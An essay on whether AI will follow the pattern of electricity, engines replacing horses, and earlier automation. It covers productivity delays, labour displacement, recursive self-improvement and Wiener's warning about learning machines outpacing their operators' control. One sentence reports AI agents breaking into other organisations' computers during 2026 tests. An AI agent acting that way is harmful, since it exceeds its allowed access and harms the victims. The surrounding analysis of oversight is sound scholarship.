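In a nineteenth-century factory, a steam engine or water wheel turned long steel shafts that hung from the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that the whole network turned from morning to night, even if only one machine was in use. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. A broken shaft could stop every machine in a room, and a broken engine could stop the factory.

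The first manufacturers to buy large motors usually put them where the engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, ran 1,200 looms from a single motor this way. Electricity let the mill draw its power from a dam upriver, but everything between the motor and the looms stayed the same.

Engineers then divided machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, so that they could switch off one group while the others ran. Devine reports that this typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so even a 25% saving on fuel would have cut total costs by less than 1%. Few owners would rebuild a factory for so small a saving.

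### Small motors and new layouts

The large gains came when manufacturers put a separate motor on each machine, an arrangement called unit drive. Many engineers thought it wasteful at first because it often needed five to seven times as much total motor capacity as having a group of machines share one motor. Machines in a group rarely need full power at the same moment, so a fairly small motor can drive them all, but a separate motor must be large enough for its own machine's heaviest load.

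Electric motors let manufacturers put machines wherever they liked, so they arranged them in the order of the work and parts travelled shorter distances. Without belts in the way, overhead cranes could reach any part of the floor. Roofs could be lighter and have more skylights, and owners could extend a building without stopping production to rehang the shafts. The US Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without enlarging its building. Samuel Vauclain, the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the old system.

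In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that manufacturers had told him output often rose by 20 to 30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. These were enthusiasts reporting to other enthusiasts, so the typical gain was probably smaller. But a 20% rise in output lowers the cost of those inputs per unit of output by about 17%, which is far more than the saving on coal.

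### Why productivity rose decades late

Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, gives figures for both the spread of motors and the growth of productivity:

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for factory machinery | Growth in output per hour over the previous decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 1% | 27% |
| 1899 | 5% | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 14% |
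| 1919 | 53% | 12% |
| 1929 | 78% | 72% |
| 1939 | 86% | 17% (from 1929 to 1937) |

David's main explanation was that manufacturers had no reason to scrap old factories that still worked. Suppose an old factory spends $80 on wages and materials for each item it makes, and building the factory adds another $20 per item. An electric factory costs $65 per item to run and $25 per item to build. A new manufacturer will choose electricity, because the total is $90 instead of $100. But someone who already owns the old factory can't recover the $20. Replacing it would mean paying $90 per item instead of $80, so the owner waits until the old factory wears out or the new ones improve. Some waited a very long time, and a shoe factory in Maine was still turning its shafts with electric motors in 1962.

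Manufacturers also had to wait years for machine tools designed for electric motors and for utilities that could supply cheap power. In 1904 several of the largest makers of lathes had adapted only 30% of their models for individual motors. Many small firms could not afford a power station and had to wait for utilities to sell them electricity. In 1909 factories generated their own power for 64% of their motor capacity. Utilities then built large steam turbines, which made electricity cheaper, and by 1919 utilities supplied the power for 57% of motor capacity.

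Expertise was also scarce. Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes David's point that architects and engineers had to work out the details separately for many kinds of factory in many places. Some utilities tried to speed this up; from 1905, for example, Detroit Edison lent manufacturers motors and sent engineers to install them for free.

Electricity was probably not the only cause of the boom in the 1920s. Large companies had learned to coordinate production through salaried managers. Immigration had fallen during the war and Congress then restricted it, which gave employers another reason to save labour. But David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, point out that the new electric factories saved capital as well as labour. In Devine's figures, output per unit of capital fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then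 rose by half in ten years. If employers had only been replacing expensive workers with machines, output per unit of capital would probably have kept falling.

David's line about dynamos is also a little misleading. In 1900 electric motors supplied under 5% of the power for factory machinery, and only 3% of American homes had electric light. Dynamos were not everywhere, so it isn't surprising that they hardly affected the statistics. Factories spent most of the forty-year delay without motors. Once motors provided about half the power, productivity began to rise quickly within a few years. So electricity doesn't show that every general-purpose technology needs forty years to raise productivity. A forecaster has to ask how quickly people are adopting the new technology and how much they must rebuild to use it well.

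### The productivity J-curve

Productivity can appear to fall when a useful technology arrives. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained why in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Companies have to redesign jobs, train people and organise their data before a new technology makes them more productive. This work uses labour and money, but statisticians mostly don't count the result as output, because nobody sells it.

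A company with 100 workers who each make one unit a year might adopt AI and assign ten of them to reorganise the business for two years. In the third year, those ten would return to making goods, and the 100 workers would make 115 units.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers reorganising | Measured output per worker | Efficiency after counting the hidden investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
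| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 1.15 | 1.10 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year, although the ten workers were producing something useful. In the third year the statistics overstate the gain. The company has given up 20 units of output to reorganise. If an investment of that size normally has to earn 25% a year to cover its wear and a reasonable profit, then 5 of the 15 extra units are the return on that investment, and only the other 10 come from greater efficiency. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

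After adjusting for hidden investments connected with computers and software, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that American productivity in 2017 was about 16% above the official level. Nobody records these investments directly, so the estimate depends on inferring their size from companies' stock market values.

The J-curve can also become an excuse for a technology that doesn't work. In the first two years, a company reorganising itself around a useless technology would have the same figures as one reorganising around a useful one. Anyone who cites the J-curve to explain disappointing results from AI should therefore have evidence that companies are reorganising, and should say when they expect the benefits.

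### AI as "normal technology"

In 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology* by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. They predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They revised parts of their position in 2026, but their argument about speed is still the obvious place to test the comparison with electricity.

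Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into invention, product development, adoption and diffusion. Inventors develop new methods, such as large language models, and companies turn them into products. A person or firm then decides to use a product, and its use gradually spreads through society. Narayanan and Kapoor think each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention doesn't necessarily mean faster economic change.

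Product development is slow when mistakes have serious consequences and nobody can simulate the real world well. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improve by driving and learning from the results, but their developers have spent more than two decades on them. They couldn't collect data by putting thousands of unsafe cars on public roads.

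Safety concerns also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had previously studied about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant would commit another crime. Most of these uses relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. More complex methods can fail in ways that testers miss. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already noticed.

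Diffusion is slow because organisations have to change. Much of what employees know is not written down, so an AI system can't learn it by reading. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt the common claim that AI has spread faster than personal computers. People had to buy a computer, whereas they can try a chatbot for free and then stop using it.

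They apply the argument to risk as well as growth. They think most of AI's benefits and dangers come from deploying it rather than developing it, so slow diffusion should give institutions time to respond.

### The AI Futures Project's objections

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to improve itself very rapidly at some point in the next two to ten years. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Hospitals still have no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but in one study 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT to help make clinical decisions, often without asking the hospital. A survey of lawyers found that the share using AI had risen from 19% to 79% in a year.

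These surveys give little information about how much the doctors and lawyers relied on AI, which was Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about such figures. The AI Futures Project replies that hours of use are a poor measure of importance. Most people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, but it has changed retailing, and an official could ask a chatbot for a tariff policy in a single sitting. That is right, but the history of factories suggests another doubt. A doctor who pastes a treatment plan into a chatbot may catch some errors, but this improves one step and leaves the hospital as it was. Manufacturers who replaced the steam engine and kept the shafts made a similar change, but the larger gains from electricity came from redesigning the whole factory.

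Still, old equipment is less of an obstacle to AI than it was to electricity. The doctor already has a phone and an internet connection, and can use AI without rebuilding anything. Hospitals may need to change their procedures, contracts and legal responsibilities, which can be as hard to replace as a building. But they can change these one department at a time, without waiting for old equipment to wear out.

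The group's more important point is that AI could matter without spreading through the whole economy. In its scenario, the decisive users are the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. AI companies are lightly regulated, know the technology well and can use a new model as soon as they finish training it, so Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about hospitals and courts hardly applies to them.

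The AI Futures Project also doubts that the world sets a fixed limit on how fast anything can learn. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. If self-driving cars need decades, the group says, it is because current AI learns much less from each hour of experience than people do. Future systems may learn as efficiently as people or more so.

This is a good reply about learning but a weaker one about testing. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car beats the American rate of about 12 deaths per billion miles, its developer would need a fleet to drive about 250 million miles without a death:

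(12 ÷ 1,000,000,000) × 250,000,000 = 3 expected deaths, and a fleet that was no safer would have about a 5% chance of having none

The car's ability to learn makes no difference to this calculation. Developers can shorten the process by counting injuries and minor crashes, which are far more common than deaths, or by running many cars at once. But societies usually want evidence before they trust a machine with people's lives, and some evidence takes time to collect. An AI company can use its own model to write software without passing such a test, unless someone requires one.

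Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation of AI research to increase gradually, with no single moment when AI begins to improve itself. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no such moment but doesn't find this reassuring, because growth without a sudden jump can still be extremely fast.

### Adoption and output in 2026

Individuals have adopted AI much faster than they adopted electricity, which needed wires to every building. In October 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, Altman said that 800 million people used it every week.

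Companies have adopted AI more slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) discusses the Census Bureau's regular survey of American businesses, in which the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. That is 6 percentage points a year, about twice as fast as electric motors' share of factory power grew between 1909 and 1919. But a business counts as a user in the survey even if it uses AI very little, while the figures for motors measure how much of the power they supplied. If historians instead counted every factory with at least one motor, electricity would seem to have spread faster.

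In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion said they were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. This looks like the bottom of a J-curve, but it is also what we would expect if agents were not worth the money. Earnings are also an imperfect test, because if every company in an industry becomes more efficient, competition may force them all to cut prices, and the benefit will go to their customers.

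Software is the best place to look for a large effect, because programmers adopted AI early and can use it without new buildings or machinery. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise correspondingly (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

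A simple model shows how the first two figures could fit together. Suppose coding takes a share *s* of the work needed for a release, and AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. Releases then rise by 30% if

(1 − *s*) + *s*/2.8 = 1/1.3, so *s* ≈ 0.36

On these assumptions, coding was about 36% of the work. The rest might include deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only about 56%. To get more, companies would have to speed up the other work as well, just as manufacturers had to rearrange their factories. The model is crude, because 180% was the largest increase in activity rather than a typical one, and AI may produce code that nobody needs. It also can't explain the downloads, though people may already have as many apps as they want.

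The figures so far support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the wider economy, though fast growth in individual use supports their critics. The figures give little evidence for or against the AI Futures Project's central claim, which is about what happens inside a few companies.

### A technology that takes part in research

The strongest reason to doubt the comparison with electricity is that AI systems already do some of the work of designing their successors, while electricity could not invent anything. Electric light and power helped researchers work, and sales of electricity paid for better turbines, which made power cheaper and attracted more customers. But people still had to design each new turbine.

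The companies' own figures suggest this share is growing quickly. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company added to its software in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, a person had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that took the system four to eight hours.

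Nobody outside the companies has checked these figures, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26%. The companies also have mixed incentives, because impressive numbers attract investors but make regulation more likely. Even if the figures are accurate, writing 80% of the code is not the same as doing 80% of the research, as the gap between coding and releases suggests. A company needs to know how much faster it is making better models.

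### Can AI research sustain its own acceleration?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to work out whether AI contributes enough to research to keep it accelerating by itself. Under what they call self-sustaining acceleration, progress would keep speeding up even if companies stopped hiring researchers and buying more chips.

In their basic model, researchers find better algorithms, which need less computing power to reach the same performance. These make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find the next improvement. But improvements also tend to get harder to find, because researchers make the easy ones first. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

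To express this in numbers, suppose algorithms become 1% more efficient. Let *d* be the percentage change this directly causes in the amount of new improvement that researchers make each year. Let *c* be the percentage by which it raises AI's capabilities. Finally, let *r* be the percentage by which a 1% rise in capabilities increases the yearly amount of improvement. Progress accelerates by itself when

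*d* + (*r* × *c*) > 1

The total has to exceed 1 because efficiency is already 1% higher. If yearly improvements grow by less than 1%, progress slows in percentage terms.

For example, if *d* is 0.4, *c* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.8, the total is 0.8. AI is helping to improve AI, but progress still slows down unless companies add more people or chips. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and *r* rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. These numbers are invented, but they show that a machine could be able to design better machines and still leave the total below 1. The mathematician I. J. Good was therefore wrong to write in 1965 that such a machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

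Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough estimate from real data, measuring capabilities with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In their model, each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive for acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that compounds to a factor of about 2.4, compared with the factor of about 4 that the model requires.

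The estimate gives the sceptics some support, but it is uncertain, partly because it relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which people judge poorly. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of the time, though they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge how much they help. Companies also don't publish how much computing power they use to run AI for their own research. Cunningham and colleagues say the effect per point has been rising lately, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

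Progress can be very fast without it. The paper cites estimates that leading companies have doubled or tripled their staff each year, and that the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. So METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier doesn't establish that AI is driving its own progress. Spending may be part of the cause. If investors stopped paying for more chips while the total was still below 1, progress would eventually slow.

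### Bottlenecks and narrow acceleration

Even if AI research began to accelerate by itself, the acceleration might not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that one to 5 units reduces the total from 100 to 55, and eliminating it reduces the total only to 50. AI can therefore at most double the overall efficiency, and then progress stalls until someone improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

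They expect AI to help most where answers are easy to check, such as making existing software run faster. It may help less with designing a new kind of model, because researchers can't tell whether a design is good without an experiment that takes a lot of computing power. Experiments already use most of the computing power. By one estimate, only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to the final training of its models. Even an AI system with thousands of good ideas would have to wait for chips to test them.

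The model also allows for an acceleration that most people would barely notice at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which help with the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could improve very quickly while broad ones lagged, perhaps because companies lacked good data on other kinds of work. AI might then transform AI laboratories and parts of mathematics and programming long before it had much effect on construction or nursing.

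In that case the AI Futures Project could be right about the laboratories and Narayanan and Kapoor right about the economy. But slow economic change would not guarantee the extra safety that Narayanan and Kapoor expect from it, because their argument assumes that danger comes mainly from deployment. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests in 2026, and the break-ins did not depend on how many hospitals or factories had adopted AI. A manufacturer that kept its old shafts delayed both the benefits of electricity and most of the accidents electricity could cause in its factory, whereas a hospital that puts off buying AI delays the benefits to its patients but can still be attacked by someone else's system.

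## Horses and engines: when machines replace workers

Electric motors changed what factory workers did, but factories still needed workers. The economist Wassily Leontief doubted that the same would be true of computers. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that people would become less important in production, just as horses had become less important in farming until tractors replaced them. In a 1982 passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he wrote that earlier machines had replaced human muscle, but computers were taking over mental work, starting with simple tasks and moving on to harder ones.

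His forecast has failed so far. American unemployment had been rising from one recession to the next and was above 10% in late 1982, but it then fell and has passed its 1982 peak only for a few months in the 2020 pandemic. *Learning More from Horse Employment History*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the comparison is still worth studying because horses also kept their jobs through many inventions before one replaced them.

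### Why railways created work for horses

Railways did destroy some work for horses. In early 1830, twenty-nine horse-drawn coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester. A railway opened between the two cities that September, and by 1833 only one coach was left.

But a train couldn't deliver goods to a shop door. Morris (2007), in *From Horse Power to Horsepower*, explains that horses collected and delivered nearly everything that travelled by rail, so more rail freight meant more work for horses. Railway companies tended to own the largest fleets of horses in nineteenth-century cities. In economic terms, trains were a substitute for horses on long journeys but a complement on short ones, where they made horses more valuable. In ten large American cities, the number of teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons, rose by 328% between 1870 and 1900, about three times as fast as the population.

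The historian Ann Greene argues that mechanisation generally increased the need for horses in the nineteenth century, because horses powered many of the new machines. According to census figures in The Victorian Web, the United States had 4.3 million horses and mules in 1840 and 27.5 million in 1910.

### How engines replaced them

Petrol vehicles could make both long and short journeys. Traffic counts in New York first found more cars than horses in 1912, and trucks replaced horse-drawn carts in the 1920s. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, report that the number of horses kept outside farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925.

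Horses lasted longer on farms. Early tractors were huge and could plough a field but couldn't weed between rows of growing crops. In 1915 the magazine *Prairie Farmer* assured its readers that tractors would take over the heavy work and leave their horses in better condition and better spirits. In 1924 a manufacturer introduced the Farmall, which could work among growing crops, and in the 1930s rubber tyres made tractors useful for hauling.

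The number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. The table combines later counts from Kilby's *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (2007) with Olmstead and Rhode's estimates of tractors' share of pulling power on farms.

| Year | Horses and mules (millions) | Tractors' share of pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 | 65% |
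| 1950 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.1 | 97% |

The total fell by 88% from its peak, and even that understates how much work horses lost. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) describes a government survey of farms that still worked their animals in 1956. About two-thirds of those farms did so on fewer than ten days that year.

While tractors were replacing horses and mules, someone could reasonably have concluded that farms would go on using both. In 1940, 53% of farms had horses or mules but no tractor, while under 5% had a tractor but no horses or mules. Many farmers with tractors kept a team for the jobs that tractors did badly.

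### Comparative advantage and the cost of keeping a horse

Economists who reject Leontief's comparison often appeal to comparative advantage. Even if a machine is better than a person at everything, its lead will be larger at some tasks than at others, so it makes sense to give the person the work where that lead is smallest. Mokyr and two co-authors wrote in 2015 that this principle "strongly suggests" most workers will still have useful tasks. The LessWrong essay argues in response that the principle also applied to horses.

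Suppose a tractor can plough 10 acres or haul 100 loads in a day, while a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 loads. The tractor is better at both. But each acre the tractor ploughs means 10 fewer loads hauled, while each acre the horse ploughs means only 5 fewer. The horse therefore has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

Now suppose any farmer can hire a tractor for 6 a day. Ploughing an acre by tractor costs 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6, so nobody will pay more than 0.6 for a horse to do it. Hauling would earn the horse's owner even less, 5 × (6 ÷ 100) = 0.3. Ploughing is still the best use of the horse, but if the horse costs 1 a day to keep, the owner loses 0.4 a day.

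| Daily cost of a tractor | Most a horse can earn by ploughing | Most it can earn by hauling | Best earnings minus upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.4 |

The horse has the same comparative advantage in every row. An owner can use comparative advantage to decide which job to give a horse, but not whether the horse is worth keeping.

This calculation assumes that farmers can get as many tractors as they want at the going price. The economist Noah Smith argued in 2024 that computing power will stay limited, so using AI for work people could do would mean giving up a more valuable use of that power. In the example, if tractors were scarce and could earn 30 a day doing something else, ploughing an acre by tractor would really cost 3, and the horse would be worth keeping again. Smith's argument is sound as long as the shortage lasts, but companies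 are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to end it.

Cheap tractors also made horses cheaper to feed, because farmers needed less hay and its price fell by half between 1910 and 1930. Readers of the LessWrong essay asked why this hadn't saved the horse, and its author suggested that other costs, such as stabling and the farmer's time, had not fallen in the same way. In the example, the horse would be worth keeping again if its upkeep fell below 0.6. The equivalent question for people is whether AI would reduce the cost of living faster than it reduced wages. AI might make legal advice almost free, but it would do much less to lower the price of land in a crowded city.

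Workers also differ from horses in that no owner decides whether to keep them. A person whose work is worth less than their living costs could keep working for very low pay if the law allowed it, but would need some other income to live on. So if Leontief is right about people, the result might be low wages as much as unemployment.

### Why people may fare better than horses

Clark (2006), in *A Farewell to Alms*, notes that Britain's working horses disappeared once their value in production fell below the cost of their feed. He thinks unskilled workers, who might have expected a similar fate, gained more from industrialisation than anyone else, but adds that nothing guarantees this will continue.

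One explanation is that horses offered mostly strength, which engines replaced, while people could move to work that needed judgement or dexterity. Albrecht, in *You are not a horse*, says the analogy depends on assuming that AI will become a perfect substitute for people, which is the point in dispute. He is right that the assumption needs a defence. But early tractors were poor substitutes for horses, and manufacturers fixed their faults one at a time over about thirty years. A list of things AI can't yet do is therefore weak evidence about what it will be able to do later.

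Other replies are about income. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, wrote that "human beings are not horses", since they can reason and vote. He wanted governments to shorten the working week and supplement wages, so that everyone would share the remaining work. He pointed out that shorter hours had absorbed much of the labour that machines saved as the average manufacturing week fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, but that the week had then stopped getting shorter.

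Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, in an essay excerpted in DeLong's *Must-Read* (2015), add that people, unlike horses, can own capital, so a worker with shares in an AI company would profit if the company succeeded. They acknowledge that a small part of the population owns most capital. Voters could correct that, but they would have to act while they still had influence. Workers can strike partly because employers need them, so they would lose that power if employers no longer did.

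Brynjolfsson and McAfee also expect people to go on wanting other people, as nurses, teachers or performers. Horses give a rough idea of how much such demand can help, because people came to want them for riding, racing and company. The American Horse Council estimated that the horse population had recovered to 9.2 million by 2003, but this was still only about a third of the number of horses and mules in 1910, when the economy depended on them. People may well value human company more than they value horses, but they would also need the money to pay for it.

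### New tasks

The strongest reply is that technology has created work as well as destroyed it. Economists led by David Autor found that about 60% of Americans in 2018 worked in occupations that had not existed in 1940. Retraining helps displaced workers only if such new work exists.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, estimated that automation reduced the demand for American labour by about 0.5% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by almost exactly as much. From 1987 to 2017, before ChatGPT existed, automation reduced demand by 0.7% a year, and new tasks offset only half of that.

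Horses had new tasks too, such as towing canal boats and delivering rail freight. They lost them when engines became able to do both the new tasks and the old ones. The effect on people therefore depends on whether they or machines do the new work, as well as on how much of it appears.

In *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity*, Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues (2024) give the optimistic view from inside Google. They argue that technology tends to replace tasks rather than whole jobs and has not caused mass unemployment. But they also say that modern AI, unlike earlier automation, can learn from examples without step-by-step instructions. This weakens the lesson they draw from history. When programmers had to write down every step, automating a new task took time, and people did the work in the meantime. If an AI system could learn a new task as quickly as a person, that interval would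 shrink.

### Bank tellers and cash machines

The bank teller is the standard example of a job that survived automation. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, reports that the number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010. Yet the number of tellers rose slightly, from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010.

The economist James Bessen explained that cash machines let banks run a branch with fewer tellers, and the average number in an urban branch fell by more than a third between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by over 40%. Legal changes that let banks expand also contributed. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards.

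The example of bank tellers was always a little less encouraging than it sounds, because the American labour force grew by over 40% between 1980 and 2010, so tellers became a smaller share of it. After 2010, customers began to bank on their phones, banks closed branches, and by 2023 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted only about 350,000 tellers.

Cash machines affected tellers much as railways affected horses, by taking over one task and making the others more worthwhile. Phones were more like the petrol engine, because they left many customers with no reason to visit a branch. People who cited tellers as proof that automation doesn't destroy jobs drew that conclusion too early, though a teller who started work in 1980 could still have had a full career.

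### Young workers in 2026

Sharma (2026) argues in *No fear of the future* that AI threatens to push moderately skilled office workers out of work, whereas steam, electricity and computers all eventually raised the rewards for such workers. His column gives no figures on AI's effect on jobs.

The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* used payroll records covering millions of American workers. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, while employment of older people in those occupations held steady or grew. An August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, put young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. This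 is a relative figure, so it doesn't mean that 19% of them lost their jobs.

In the update, the researchers found no general collapse in employment. That is reassuring about the present, but it is much weaker evidence about what will happen when most American businesses use AI, because only about a fifth did in 2026.

The concentration of losses among the young also fits the history of horses. Csorba's figures show that the number of horses and mules on farms fell by 314,000 in 1940, but inspected slaughterhouses took only about 19,000. Farmers must have let most old animals live out their lives without breeding replacements. Similarly, an employer that expects to need fewer people can keep its experienced staff and stop hiring beginners.

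Remote work is another possible cause. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI can also be done from home, which makes beginners harder to train and gives employers a reason to prefer people with experience. The economists Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied software engineers at a large American company. Before the pandemic, engineers who worked in the same building as their whole team received 22% more feedback on their code than those with distant teammates. This advantage largely disappeared when the offices closed.

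The Stanford researchers tested this explanation in 2025 by leaving out occupations that people can easily do remotely, and they still found a gap. That makes remote work less likely to be the whole explanation, but it could still account for part of the gap in office jobs. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic began to cut back. The researchers tried to allow for these changes by comparing workers of different ages and occupations within the same company.

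Figures on recent graduates are another reason for caution. For decades, recent graduates were usually less likely to be unemployed than other American workers. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, this pattern had reversed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so AI can't have started the trend, although it may have made it worse. Overall, AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in a few occupations, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

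### What would show that AI is different?

If AI follows the pattern of earlier machines, the gap for young workers should eventually stop growing as they move into other occupations, including new ones. AI would clearly depart from that pattern if employment also fell among experienced workers, in many occupations at once, while customers bought more of what those occupations produce. Tellers kept their jobs for decades because cheaper branches led banks to open more of them. Rising demand would no longer protect jobs in this way if demand for legal work or software grew rapidly and companies met it without hiring.

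Statisticians could also follow people who lose their jobs to AI. In past waves of automation, many displaced workers took a pay cut, but most eventually found other work. It would be a bad sign if people displaced by AI kept losing jobs in one occupation after another, or if companies gave newly invented tasks to AI from the start. It would also be a bad sign if a person working with AI did no better than AI alone, because an employer would then have little reason to pay for both.

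Output per worker would be a poor guide to whether machines are replacing workers. Leontief pointed out that if economists had divided each year's harvest by the number of horses, horses would have seemed increasingly productive as tractors replaced them. Similarly, a telephone company's output per operator becomes infinite when it has no operators left.

Workers' share of national income is more informative, but it has to be read together with growth. If the share fell from 60% to 40% while national income doubled, workers as a group would still receive a third more than before, since 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, up from 0.6. Owners stopped keeping horses for work because the value of that work fell below the cost of keeping them. The closest equivalent for people would be a long fall in what typical wages can buy while the economy as a whole grew fast.

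## Chess engines and medical diagnosis: when the tool is better than its user

A farmer who replaced his horses with a tractor could see whether it had ploughed the field and stop it if it went the wrong way. The mathematician Norbert Wiener doubted that people would keep this kind of control over machines that learn. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he warned that a machine may act too fast for its operator to correct it, much as a driver may see a wall too late to stop the car.

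### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener's argument requires only that a machine be faster than people, not more intelligent. He wrote that people might be able to understand everything a machine did, but perhaps not until long after it had finished. In his example, a bottle factory is programmed to produce as much as possible, and the unsold bottles bankrupt its owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine they can't interrupt should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

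Some of Wiener's evidence came from checkers (draughts). Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that changed how it evaluated positions as it gained experience. Samuel reported that a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. It needed only the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, without being told how much weight to give each one. Wiener concluded that the people who made such machines no longer had complete control of them.

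Samuel disagreed, and *Science* published his refutation four months after Wiener's article. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from an occasional malfunction (extract in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and Samuel (1981), in draft comments on Wiener's work, still considered Wiener's fears "largely unjustified".

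By 1981 computers had certainly done far more good than harm, but Wiener's warning doesn't depend on machines having a will. His bottle factory does what its owner programmed it to do, and the owner goes bankrupt because he programmed the wrong thing and noticed too late. Samuel also accepted that a machine could derive "subsidiary intentions" from its instructions, and its programmer may not foresee them. He wrote the rules by which his program learned, but he couldn't have written the strategy it ended up with, or he would have played that way himself. Developers of modern AI models know even less in advance, because the models learn from enormous amounts of text rather than a short list of features.

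### What using a tool requires

Someone who uses a tool has to specify the task, judge the result and intervene in time if something goes wrong. All of this is easy with a hammer, but each part can get harder as a tool improves.

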